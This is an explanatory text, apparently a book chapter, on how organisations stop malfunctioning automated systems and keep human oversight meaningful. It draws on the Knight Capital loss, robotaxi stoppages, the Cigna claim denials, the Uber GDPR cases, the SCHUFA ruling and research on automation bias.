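On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it didn't stop a faulty trading program in time. The program was conventional software, but its overseers faced the same problem as those of a fast AI system. The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

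In the days before, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order happened to activate it. The function had once stopped trading when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter it relied on in 2005 and never retested the function, so it kept trading. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to over 4 million trades, and the eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million for each of those minutes.

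Knight could have noticed the fault before losing any money. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, and the market didn't open until 9:30. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them.

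The engineers then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers began to run the old function too, which made the problem worse.

Knight used up the time it had trying to understand the problem. Staff could see that the account was far over its limit without knowing about the eighth server, and this alone could have been a reason to disconnect the system and investigate afterwards. Disconnecting it would have made customers wait, and the system normally handled about 1 percent or more of all trading in listed US shares. But Knight had no procedure to help staff weigh those consequences. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

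### When stopping is dangerous

Whether a system can safely just stop depends on what it is doing. A car that stops in the middle of a road can cause a crash, whereas a trading program that stops sending orders does little further damage.

On 31 March 2026, about 80 to 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on main roads in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, the cars had lost contact with the company's servers and followed a "minimum risk" rule to stop where they were. Several vehicles hit them from behind, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The police reported no injuries and gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. Baidu had still not published the exact cause when the service partly restarted in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

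If 凤凰网 is right about the lost connection, the stop also left no one able to move the cars remotely. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires automated cars to handle such situations with their onboard systems when remote help fails.

The US robotaxi company Waymo had a different problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across the city. Its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that this was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that a surge in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion in some cases. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars froze and caused traffic jams. The cars were waiting as a precaution, but a car that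 waits in a junction blocks ambulances as well as other traffic.

Stopping a system can do harm in an office too. Suppose the agency's system is paying 600 people overnight, and someone stops it when it has sent 412 payments but recorded only 411. If it starts again from the beginning, it pays 412 people twice. If it continues from its records, it pays one person twice. If nobody restarts it, 188 people can't pay their rent in the morning.

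Part of the solution is what ISO/IEC calls an "atomic operation", which happens either completely or not at all. If sending and recording a payment form one atomic operation, the system can only stop between payments, so it can resume in the right place. Atomic operations don't recover money already sent to the wrong person. ISO/IEC cautions that some side effects are irreversible, and the same applies to emails an AI agent sent before someone interrupted it.

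### Four ways to limit the damage

| Remedy | At the benefits agency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback to manual work | Caseworkers decide the claims | There may be too few of them |
| Staged shutdown | The system finishes its current payments but takes no new claims | Errors can continue while it winds down |
| Rollback | The agency returns to last month's version of the software | The old version may have faults of its own |
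| Automatic limit | The system pauses if it issues more than 60 refusals in an hour | It causes false stops and misses slow faults |

Manual work is the most flexible fallback but needs a lot of staff. If an agency receives 1,000 claims a day and each takes 12 minutes to decide from scratch, the work takes 200 hours a day. With 13 caseworkers, the agency could decide about 487 claims a day, and the backlog would grow by about 513 a day.

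A partial stop can make this manageable. If refusals have doubled to 600 a day, the agency could hold only those and let the approvals go out. Checking 600 refusals at six minutes each takes 60 hours, which eight caseworkers can do in a day. The same fault may also have corrupted the approvals, so someone should check a sample of them.

A staged shutdown works best when the system can still do something useful on its way to a safe state. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. This was much better than leaving them in the junctions, but congestion had already built up by then.

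Rolling back to an earlier version can bring back old faults, though it is attractive because it seems to need no diagnosis. Knight's engineers in effect rolled back when they removed the new code, and this revived a fault from 2005. An organisation should therefore test the old version as carefully as the new one, and check that every server is running it. Rollback also doesn't reverse decisions the system has already sent out.

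Automatic limits are the only one of these remedies that can start without a person. Knight already had them for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the program that failed. They are difficult to set because a lower limit stops a faulty system sooner but causes more false stops. If the agency's usual 40 refusals an hour arrive at random, a limit of 60 would cause a false stop about twice a year. If refusals doubled at the start of an hour, the system would pause after about 45 minutes, having issued about 30 extra refusals. A limit of 50 would stop it seven or eight minutes sooner, but cause about two false stops a week.

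Restarting also needs to happen in stages. After Google's engineers switched off the faulty function in June 2025, so many tasks restarted at once in the larger regions that they overloaded the database they relied on, according to a copy of the incident report from Ventrata, a ticketing company. The stop was in place everywhere after 40 minutes, but the whole incident lasted three hours, according to Google (2025). If the agency's system came back after two days and issued 2,000 decisions in an hour, caseworkers would have no chance to see whether the repair had worked.

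### Who may press stop?

The EU AI Act and NIST's MANAGE 2.4 both call for a way to stop the system, but the agency still has to decide who may use it and when.

Overseers have to decide whether to pause a system before they are certain it is faulty. Suppose the agency considers one wrong refusal as bad as delaying 20 claims by an hour. A one-hour pause delays 133 claims. If the system is faulty and issues 40 wrong refusals in that hour, leaving it on is as bad as delaying 800 claims by an hour. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 133 in 800, or about one in six.

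An overseer who follows this rule will sometimes stop the system when she thinks it is probably working. In the most doubtful cases, five out of six stops will be unnecessary. If her manager reprimands her for each one, she will learn to wait until she is sure, and the agency will get many more wrong refusals. The manager should instead judge a stop by what the overseer knew when she pressed the button.

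A reasonable arrangement would let any trained caseworker pause the system for an hour without permission. A longer stop could require the overseer's agreement, and a restart could require two people, since a hasty restart is usually more dangerous than a short delay. Letting more people pause the system increases the risk of misuse, for example by someone with a stolen password, so the system should check and record who pauses it.

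This works because a pause at the agency is fairly harmless. Where stopping is dangerous, the organisation has to make the stop safer before it lets more people trigger it. A taxi passenger can have a button that makes the car pull over at the next safe place, but should not have one that stops it immediately on a motorway.

### Why stop procedures need rehearsal

In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took back control a full second faster the second time than the first. That is a large gain when the average takeover time is 2.72 seconds, though these studies don't establish how long it lasts. An overseer who presses stop once in three years will be closer to a driver taking over for the first time.

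A drill also shows how long each stage takes. The agency could pause its real system on a quiet afternoon, without warning the caseworkers, and time how long it takes until letters stop going out. It should then look for claims that have neither a decision nor a place in the manual queue. It is worth repeating the drill when the usual overseer is away, because she may be the only person who knows the password.

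Small drills can be misleading. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests when its service was new, and writes that they worked well in smaller power cuts. The backlog appeared only when many cars needed help at once. Similarly, five caseworkers might easily handle a practice batch of 50 claims but be unable to keep up with 1,000.

Drills can also cause harm. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger loss, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery drill with test data. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices in the real market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system involved. According to the SEC, it didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

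## When is the human in the loop only in name?

An organisation can have a stop button, a review screen and an appeals desk but nobody in a position to use them properly. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which people are present only to check a box, because nobody built the system to use their judgement. They call the result a "veneer of human oversight" on an essentially automatic process. This is hard for outsiders to detect, since the file contains a reviewer's name and the time of approval whether or not the reviewer read anything.

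### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. An overseer is effective, meaning they can reliably reduce risk, only if some available action would avert the harm (causal power) and they know about it (epistemic access), are able to carry it out (self-control) and want to (fitting intentions).

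Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A caseworker at the benefits agency lacks it if she needs a manager's signature to change a refusal and the manager never signs. She also lacks it if her "override" button only sends a message to an inbox nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. They distinguish it from a real but unattractive option, such as stopping the whole system because of one odd letter.

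Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would help. The caseworker needs to see the payslips, but she doesn't need to understand the system completely. In many offices the documents are in a different database from the system's decisions, and a reviewer who can't open the documents can only judge whether a refusal sounds plausible. Even with the file open, she may be influenced by seeing the system's answer first. Sterz and colleagues describe how a judge who sees a high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it. One remedy is to show the system's output only after the reviewer has reached her own view, though this slows each check.

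Self-control is the ability to choose an action and follow through on it, which includes paying attention. A caseworker who has been reading refusals since eight in the morning may, by four in the afternoon, look at a yearly income and miss the word "yearly". Sterz and colleagues consider oversight ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person can't help drifting off, however conscientious the overseer is.

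Fitting intentions are the easiest condition to undermine by accident. Suppose the agency sets a target for the number of claims each caseworker completes. Confirming a refusal takes one click, while overriding it requires a written report that takes 15 minutes. A caseworker who finds ten errors in a day then spends two and a half hours on reports and completes far fewer claims than a colleague who found none. Sterz and colleagues expect that some people will leave a wrong output alone if overriding it means filing a report.

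Intentions can also conflict because one person has two jobs. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, an HR manager has to prevent unfairness in a hiring system and also invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable, she can't do both. Badly designed jobs can also lead bored overseers to change correct outputs to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* concedes that designers can't stop a person with bad intentions from doing the job badly, but argues that motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

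The four conditions are deliberately vague. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge and power, because a factory robot needs a stop button while a university admissions tool may need only a way to disregard its recommendation. This flexibility also lets an agency declare its own arrangements sufficient. In addition, the conditions describe what one person can do about one decision, so a caseworker might meet all four for any single claim but not for all the claims that arrive in a day.

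### The arithmetic of a working day

The benefits agency has five reviewers, who each have seven hours a day to check claims after half an hour of meetings and messages. Together they have 35 hours, or 2,100 minutes, to check 1,000 claims a day, which is 2.1 minutes per claim.

Comparing the system's reasoning with the documents takes six minutes. Deciding the claim independently, before looking at the system's answer, takes 12 minutes. The agency's reviewers can do 175 of these more thorough checks a day, and it would need 29 reviewers to check all 1,000 claims this way.

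If the agency still requires a reviewer to approve every claim, the reviewer will approve at least 825 of them without a proper check. Clicking through those claims at ten seconds each also takes time away from the thorough checks, reducing their number from 175 to about 163.

Even if most claims are simple, as a manager might argue, the five reviewers have too little time. If the 700 claims that the system grants need only a minute each and the 300 refusals need 12 minutes each, the work takes almost 72 hours a day, about twice what the reviewers have.

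The agency would do better to admit that it can't check everything and choose carefully which 175 claims to review. A random 175 would include about nine of the 50 errors. If the reviewers instead took the 135 claims flagged by the agency's alarm, plus 40 others, those would include at least 40 errors. The other 825 decisions would be automated, and the agency would have to tell claimants so.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

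In March 2023 the US news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a claims process at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Software checked the patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna considered the billed test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to one of Cigna's doctors for denial on medical grounds. Many states require a doctor to review such a denial.

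According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

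Each month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases. In one document, it estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal a denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of every 300,000 denials would stand without anyone looking at them again.

Cigna disputes much of this portrayal, which Cigna Healthcare (2023) called inaccurate that July. The Cigna Group says in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and takes place after the patient has received care, and that 94 percent of the claims it covers are paid automatically. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code. Cigna also says that its medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims, and that the software only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI.

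The 94 percent figure is relevant to whether the process is useful, but it doesn't measure how carefully doctors read the other 6 percent. Whether the software counts as AI matters little for oversight, since a doctor can approve the results of a simple list as blindly as those of a neural network. A scorecard for speed can discourage doctors from reading files even if nobody rewards them for saying no.

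The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna customers suing the company allege "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Even on Cigna's account, the doctor looked mainly at what the software had already compared. Such a review could reveal a matching error, but not a patient whose circumstances the list didn't account for.

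Nick van Terheyden may have been such a patient. His doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test because of persistent bone pain, and it confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent doctor decided in his favour seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor apparently did consult his records, so the case also shows that a reviewer can read the file and still make the wrong decision.

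No court has yet decided how the doctors really worked. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the customers' main claim but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead. Courthouse News reports that the judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is needed. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

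### Article 22 and the Uber drivers

Under European data protection law, it matters whether a human reviewer is real or nominal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or has the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

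Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement took a decision outside the rule, an organisation could avoid it by paying somebody to click "approve", and the people affected would lose protections that an openly automated process would have given them. The EU's data protection authorities therefore agreed in joint guidelines in 2018 that a token gesture doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Sterz and colleagues call these conditions causal power and epistemic access. The guidelines cover fatigue and targets less clearly, though either can turn a review into a token one.

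Dutch courts applied this test to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, Uber replied that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree to each deactivation. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this explanation and found the human involvement meaningful.

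On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the lower court's finding on the human reviewers, according to Fountain Court, the chambers of a lawyer on the drivers' side. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case manually. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court found Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court had no example of the team contacting a driver after an initial block and then deciding the case on the basis of that conversation.

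On paper, Uber's procedure was stricter than the benefits agency's because two people had to agree. The district court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that people had followed it in a way that could affect the result. An agency that expects to be asked for such evidence should keep records of what its reviewers looked at, whom they contacted and which decisions they changed, because a policy document would not be enough.

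In a later, simpler case, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber had blocked some drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority CNIL, which had received the original complaint, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

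The temporary blocks are more instructive for other organisations because they show that reviewing an automatic suspension afterwards can be too late. A blocked driver earns nothing through Uber while waiting for the review. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Similarly, if the benefits agency's system stopped a claimant's payments as soon as it flagged possible fraud, a careful review two weeks later would come after the rent was due.

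Another case could extend Article 22 to decisions made too quickly for a person to review. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber also breaches the rule when its software sets drivers' pay for each ride and chooses which driver is offered it. A person can't approve every fare while a passenger waits. The foundation also argues that none of the exceptions applies. If it wins on both points, Uber would probably have to change how the software works.

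### When the score makes the decision

A reviewer may have the authority to decide but in practice follow a number from someone else's software. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent the score to banks, which made the lending decisions. SCHUFA argued that it had therefore not made any decision itself.

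The court rejected SCHUFA's argument. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Dutch parliament, the court held that Article 22 applies if a decision depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even when a human makes the final decision. In the case before the court, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, a rejected customer would have had trouble getting an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22 to explain it.

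The benefits agency's software supplier could therefore be making automated decisions even though a caseworker signs each letter. If the supplier calculates a score on its own computers and caseworkers refuse nearly everyone who scores below 0.5, the supplier may have duties of its own towards those claimants.

It is hard to say when a decision "depends mainly" on a score. Frequent agreement proves little, since even a perfect caseworker would agree with the agency's system 95 percent of the time. An inspector would learn more from the cases where they disagreed, and from whether the caseworker had information the system lacked.

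### What the regulators expect

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) published practical guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025, after consulting companies, organisations and experts (AP, *Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). The aim is to make decisions more careful and to prevent unintended exclusion or discrimination (Digital Government, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making*, 2025).

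In a letter of 8 August 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) listed conditions for using software that selects people as possible risks, for example for a fraud check. Being selected may have significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention. The organisation must also examine the risk of discrimination, address it, and check again periodically. Under this approach, the benefits agency could let software choose which claims to examine more closely, but would have to keep paying the claimants until a caseworker had looked at their claims.

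In its published response, the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) lists three serious concerns that the authority raised about its automated selection. One was that human intervention after a selection was not always meaningful, or that the tax administration had not yet been able to demonstrate that it was. As in the Uber case, an organisation whose staff do careful work can still be in difficulty if it cannot show this.

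The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The UK's data protection regulator had already advised organisations that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a system's recommendation, and should weigh it up instead of routinely applying it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) emphasises oversight before a decision takes effect, which is consistent with the position of the Dutch data protection authority (AP) on both Uber and fraud checks.

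Neither Article 22 nor the SCHUFA judgment sets a minimum time for a check, and a regulator would have trouble choosing one that suited both a parking fine and a disability claim. But a regulator could ask an organisation how long a proper check takes, how many its reviewers complete and how many hours they work. If the benefits agency answered 12 minutes, 1,000 claims and 35 hours, the regulator would know without interviewing the caseworkers that most of the checks were not real.

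### Who takes the blame?

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the system and the organisation behind it are protected while the person is harmed.

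One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that it was shut, and much of the blame fell on them. Because of how somebody else had designed the panel, the operators lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

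The benefits agency could easily treat a reviewer in the same way. She signs off on 200 claims a day, spending 2.1 minutes on each. If a refusal letter with her name on it leads to an eviction, the agency can announce that a trained member of staff reviewed the case and made a regrettable error, and perhaps send her on a course, without changing the system or the staffing.

Sterz and colleagues' theory gives a reason to reject that account. They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A reviewer with no time to read the file therefore can't have the responsibility that the agency assigns to her. The manager who decided to have five reviewers may well have it, since he could have worked out that they wouldn't have enough time, and he could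 have hired more or reduced the number of approvals. The theory also allows several people to be responsible for the same risk. Sterz and colleagues caution that it isn't a blueprint for legal responsibility, which varies between countries and areas of law.

People who are in the loop only in name seem to notice it. In an experiment on overseeing drones, described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants who had one. This gives some support to the link between choice and responsibility, but it concerns how overseers saw their own part, and courts, employers or journalists may judge them more harshly.

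In real cases, the operator and the company are often both at fault. The operator in the Tempe crash could have prevented it by watching the road, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had removed the second operator and rarely checked the recordings from inside its cars. One can blame her and still think the blame was badly distributed.

Someone should still be named. A claimant needs a person who can explain a refusal and change it, and an organisation without named people finds it easier to blame the computer. Sterz and colleagues also expect that people who have to justify their conduct may pay closer attention, although they may feel more stress. But asking people to justify only their overrides makes agreeing with the system the safe choice. If the agency wants reports on overrides, it could avoid this by also asking for reasons for a random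 sample of confirmations.

The agency could also make two named people answerable, the caseworker for how she handled a claim within the time she had, and a senior manager for the time, file access and targets she was given. For this to work, the caseworker must be able to refuse to approve claims she hasn't checked and to put the reason in writing. Once the manager has received a note explaining that five people can check 175 claims a day, not 1,000, he can't say he thought a human was reviewing them all.

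## How strong is automation bias?

A caseworker with the time, documents and authority to correct a wrong refusal can still confirm it because the system recommended it. Estimates of how often automation bias causes such errors range from a few percent of decisions to more than half, largely because researchers count different things.

### How researchers measure it

One way to measure automation bias is to give some people wrong advice and compare their decisions with those of people who get no advice. Suppose the benefits agency gives two groups of caseworkers the same 100 old claims, and shows the first group a wrong recommendation for each claim and the second group none. If the first group decides 60 claims correctly and the second decides 85, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points.

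In many experiments, however, the comparison group gets correct advice. If a third group of caseworkers were given correct advice and decided 95 claims correctly, they would score 35 points higher than the group given wrong advice. Ten of those points would come from the good advice, not from automation bias.

The other method has each person decide alone, see the system's advice and then decide again. The researcher counts the correct first judgements that people abandon after wrong advice. This connects each error more closely to the advice, but it misses errors of omission, because these occur when the system gives no advice. It also requires people to form their own view first, whereas most overseers see the system's answer straight away. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, a researcher reports that both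 laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. The method may therefore understate the bias in ordinary workplaces.

The result also depends on the denominator the researcher chooses. If the agency's caseworkers abandon ten correct judgements in a day, that is 1 percent of the 1,000 claims but 20 percent of the 50 that the system got wrong.

### The early experiments

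Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the task in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a map and several gauges. Over eight short flights, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. For half the students, the aid announced events and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

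Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed these 65 percent of the time, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

Aviation Today (2000) describes a related test in which professional pilots did no better. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in a simulator after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs to check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

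In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias overlaps with complacency, the problem that the NTSB saw in the Tempe operator, and that both depend on where people direct their attention. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed the medical research in 2012. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, reports that clinicians in those studies abandoned a right judgement after wrong advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases. It also cites a pooled estimate that faulty advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. At that rate, a doctor who would otherwise misjudge 20 patients in 100 would misjudge about 25.

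In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect when they had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Correct suggestions may have improved accuracy, so these gaps probably overstate the harm done by the wrong ones.

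### Four recent experiments

#### Physicians and ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

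According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each, and for sensible next steps. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The gap was 11.6 points before statistical adjustment and 14.0 points after it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points reported in the preprint. Physicians given error-free advice were also more accurate in their leading diagnosis, at 90.5 percent compared with 76.1 percent.

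These averages understate the effect of a single piece of bad advice. Only three of the second group's six cases contained planted errors. If its physicians did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, the raw gap on the flawed ones was about 23 points. Also, only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

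However, the comparison group had good advice, so the gap also includes help that the other group didn't get. The trial had no group without AI. It also had no group without training, so it shows that trained physicians are still susceptible, but not whether the training made them less so. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training.

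#### Pathologists counting tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with estimates from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum percentage of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires.

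In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts moved across the 25 percent line to agree with the AI, which was right 29 times and wrong 38 times. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. But the 560 include all the estimates where the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice that experts accepted must be higher.

Some of the 38 may have nothing to do with the AI. An expert who moves from 24 to 26 percent has hardly changed her mind, and estimates by eye are imprecise enough that her answer might have shifted that much without the AI. Nobody repeated the task without it, so we don't know how often this happens.

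#### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually recommended an answer, and participants could change their own.

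The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Across all of these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjustment for skill at the task, age and other differences.

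Kahn and colleagues think military education and AI training may explain the cadets' lower rate, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Fewer than half the cadets they contacted took part. The cadets also did the task in 2025, three years after the public did, and AI tools were more familiar by then.

#### Online workers checking figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online for *Bias in the Loop*, the largest of the recent experiments. Participants were asked to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person checked ten tables, and the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven contained an error.

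People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82 percent of wrong digits and similar slips, and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that took an understanding of the accounting rules to spot.

No group worked without suggestions, so some of these mistakes may not be due to automation bias. A person who doesn't know the rules can accept a wrong figure without particularly trusting AI.

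#### The results side by side

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 80 students | Unannounced events, with and without an aid | Missed 41% with it, 3% without it |
| Skitka and colleagues | The 40 students with the aid | Wrong instructions against reliable gauges | Followed 65% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Right and wrong suggestions | 37 to 60 points fewer correct ratings |
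| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Error-free advice and advice with errors in half the cases | Score 14.0 points lower, adjusted |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | First estimates and estimates after AI advice | Right judgement abandoned in 7% of all estimates |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | First and second answers when the AI was wrong | Switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% and 18.2% of rounds |
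| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | Wrong suggestions only | Accepted 18% to 69%, depending on the error |

Averaging these rows would make no sense. The benefits agency would predict that its caseworkers accept 4 of its 50 daily errors if it used the cadets' rate, but about 32 if it used the rate for the students with the flight aid, so it needs to measure how often its own caseworkers accept errors on its own claims.

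### What makes it stronger or weaker

Most studies that examine the effort of checking an AI's output find that it affects how strong automation bias is. In *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on hiring, the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the AI's output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. At the agency, a caseworker can compare an income figure with a payslip in seconds, but may need an hour to find out whether someone's illness prevents them from working. She is more likely to accept the system's answer about the illness.

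Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, but they also accepted more of the correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68 percent, against 66 for the others). At the agency, where right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, extra paperwork for overrides could even reduce the total number of mistakes, but it would harm the claimants whose wrong refusals nobody corrected.

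*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes experiments in which participants opened the information that contradicted the computer and still followed its wrong advice. The paper calls this "looking-but-not-seeing". An agency that records which documents its caseworkers open can therefore identify those who never look at the evidence, but it can't tell whether the others took it in.

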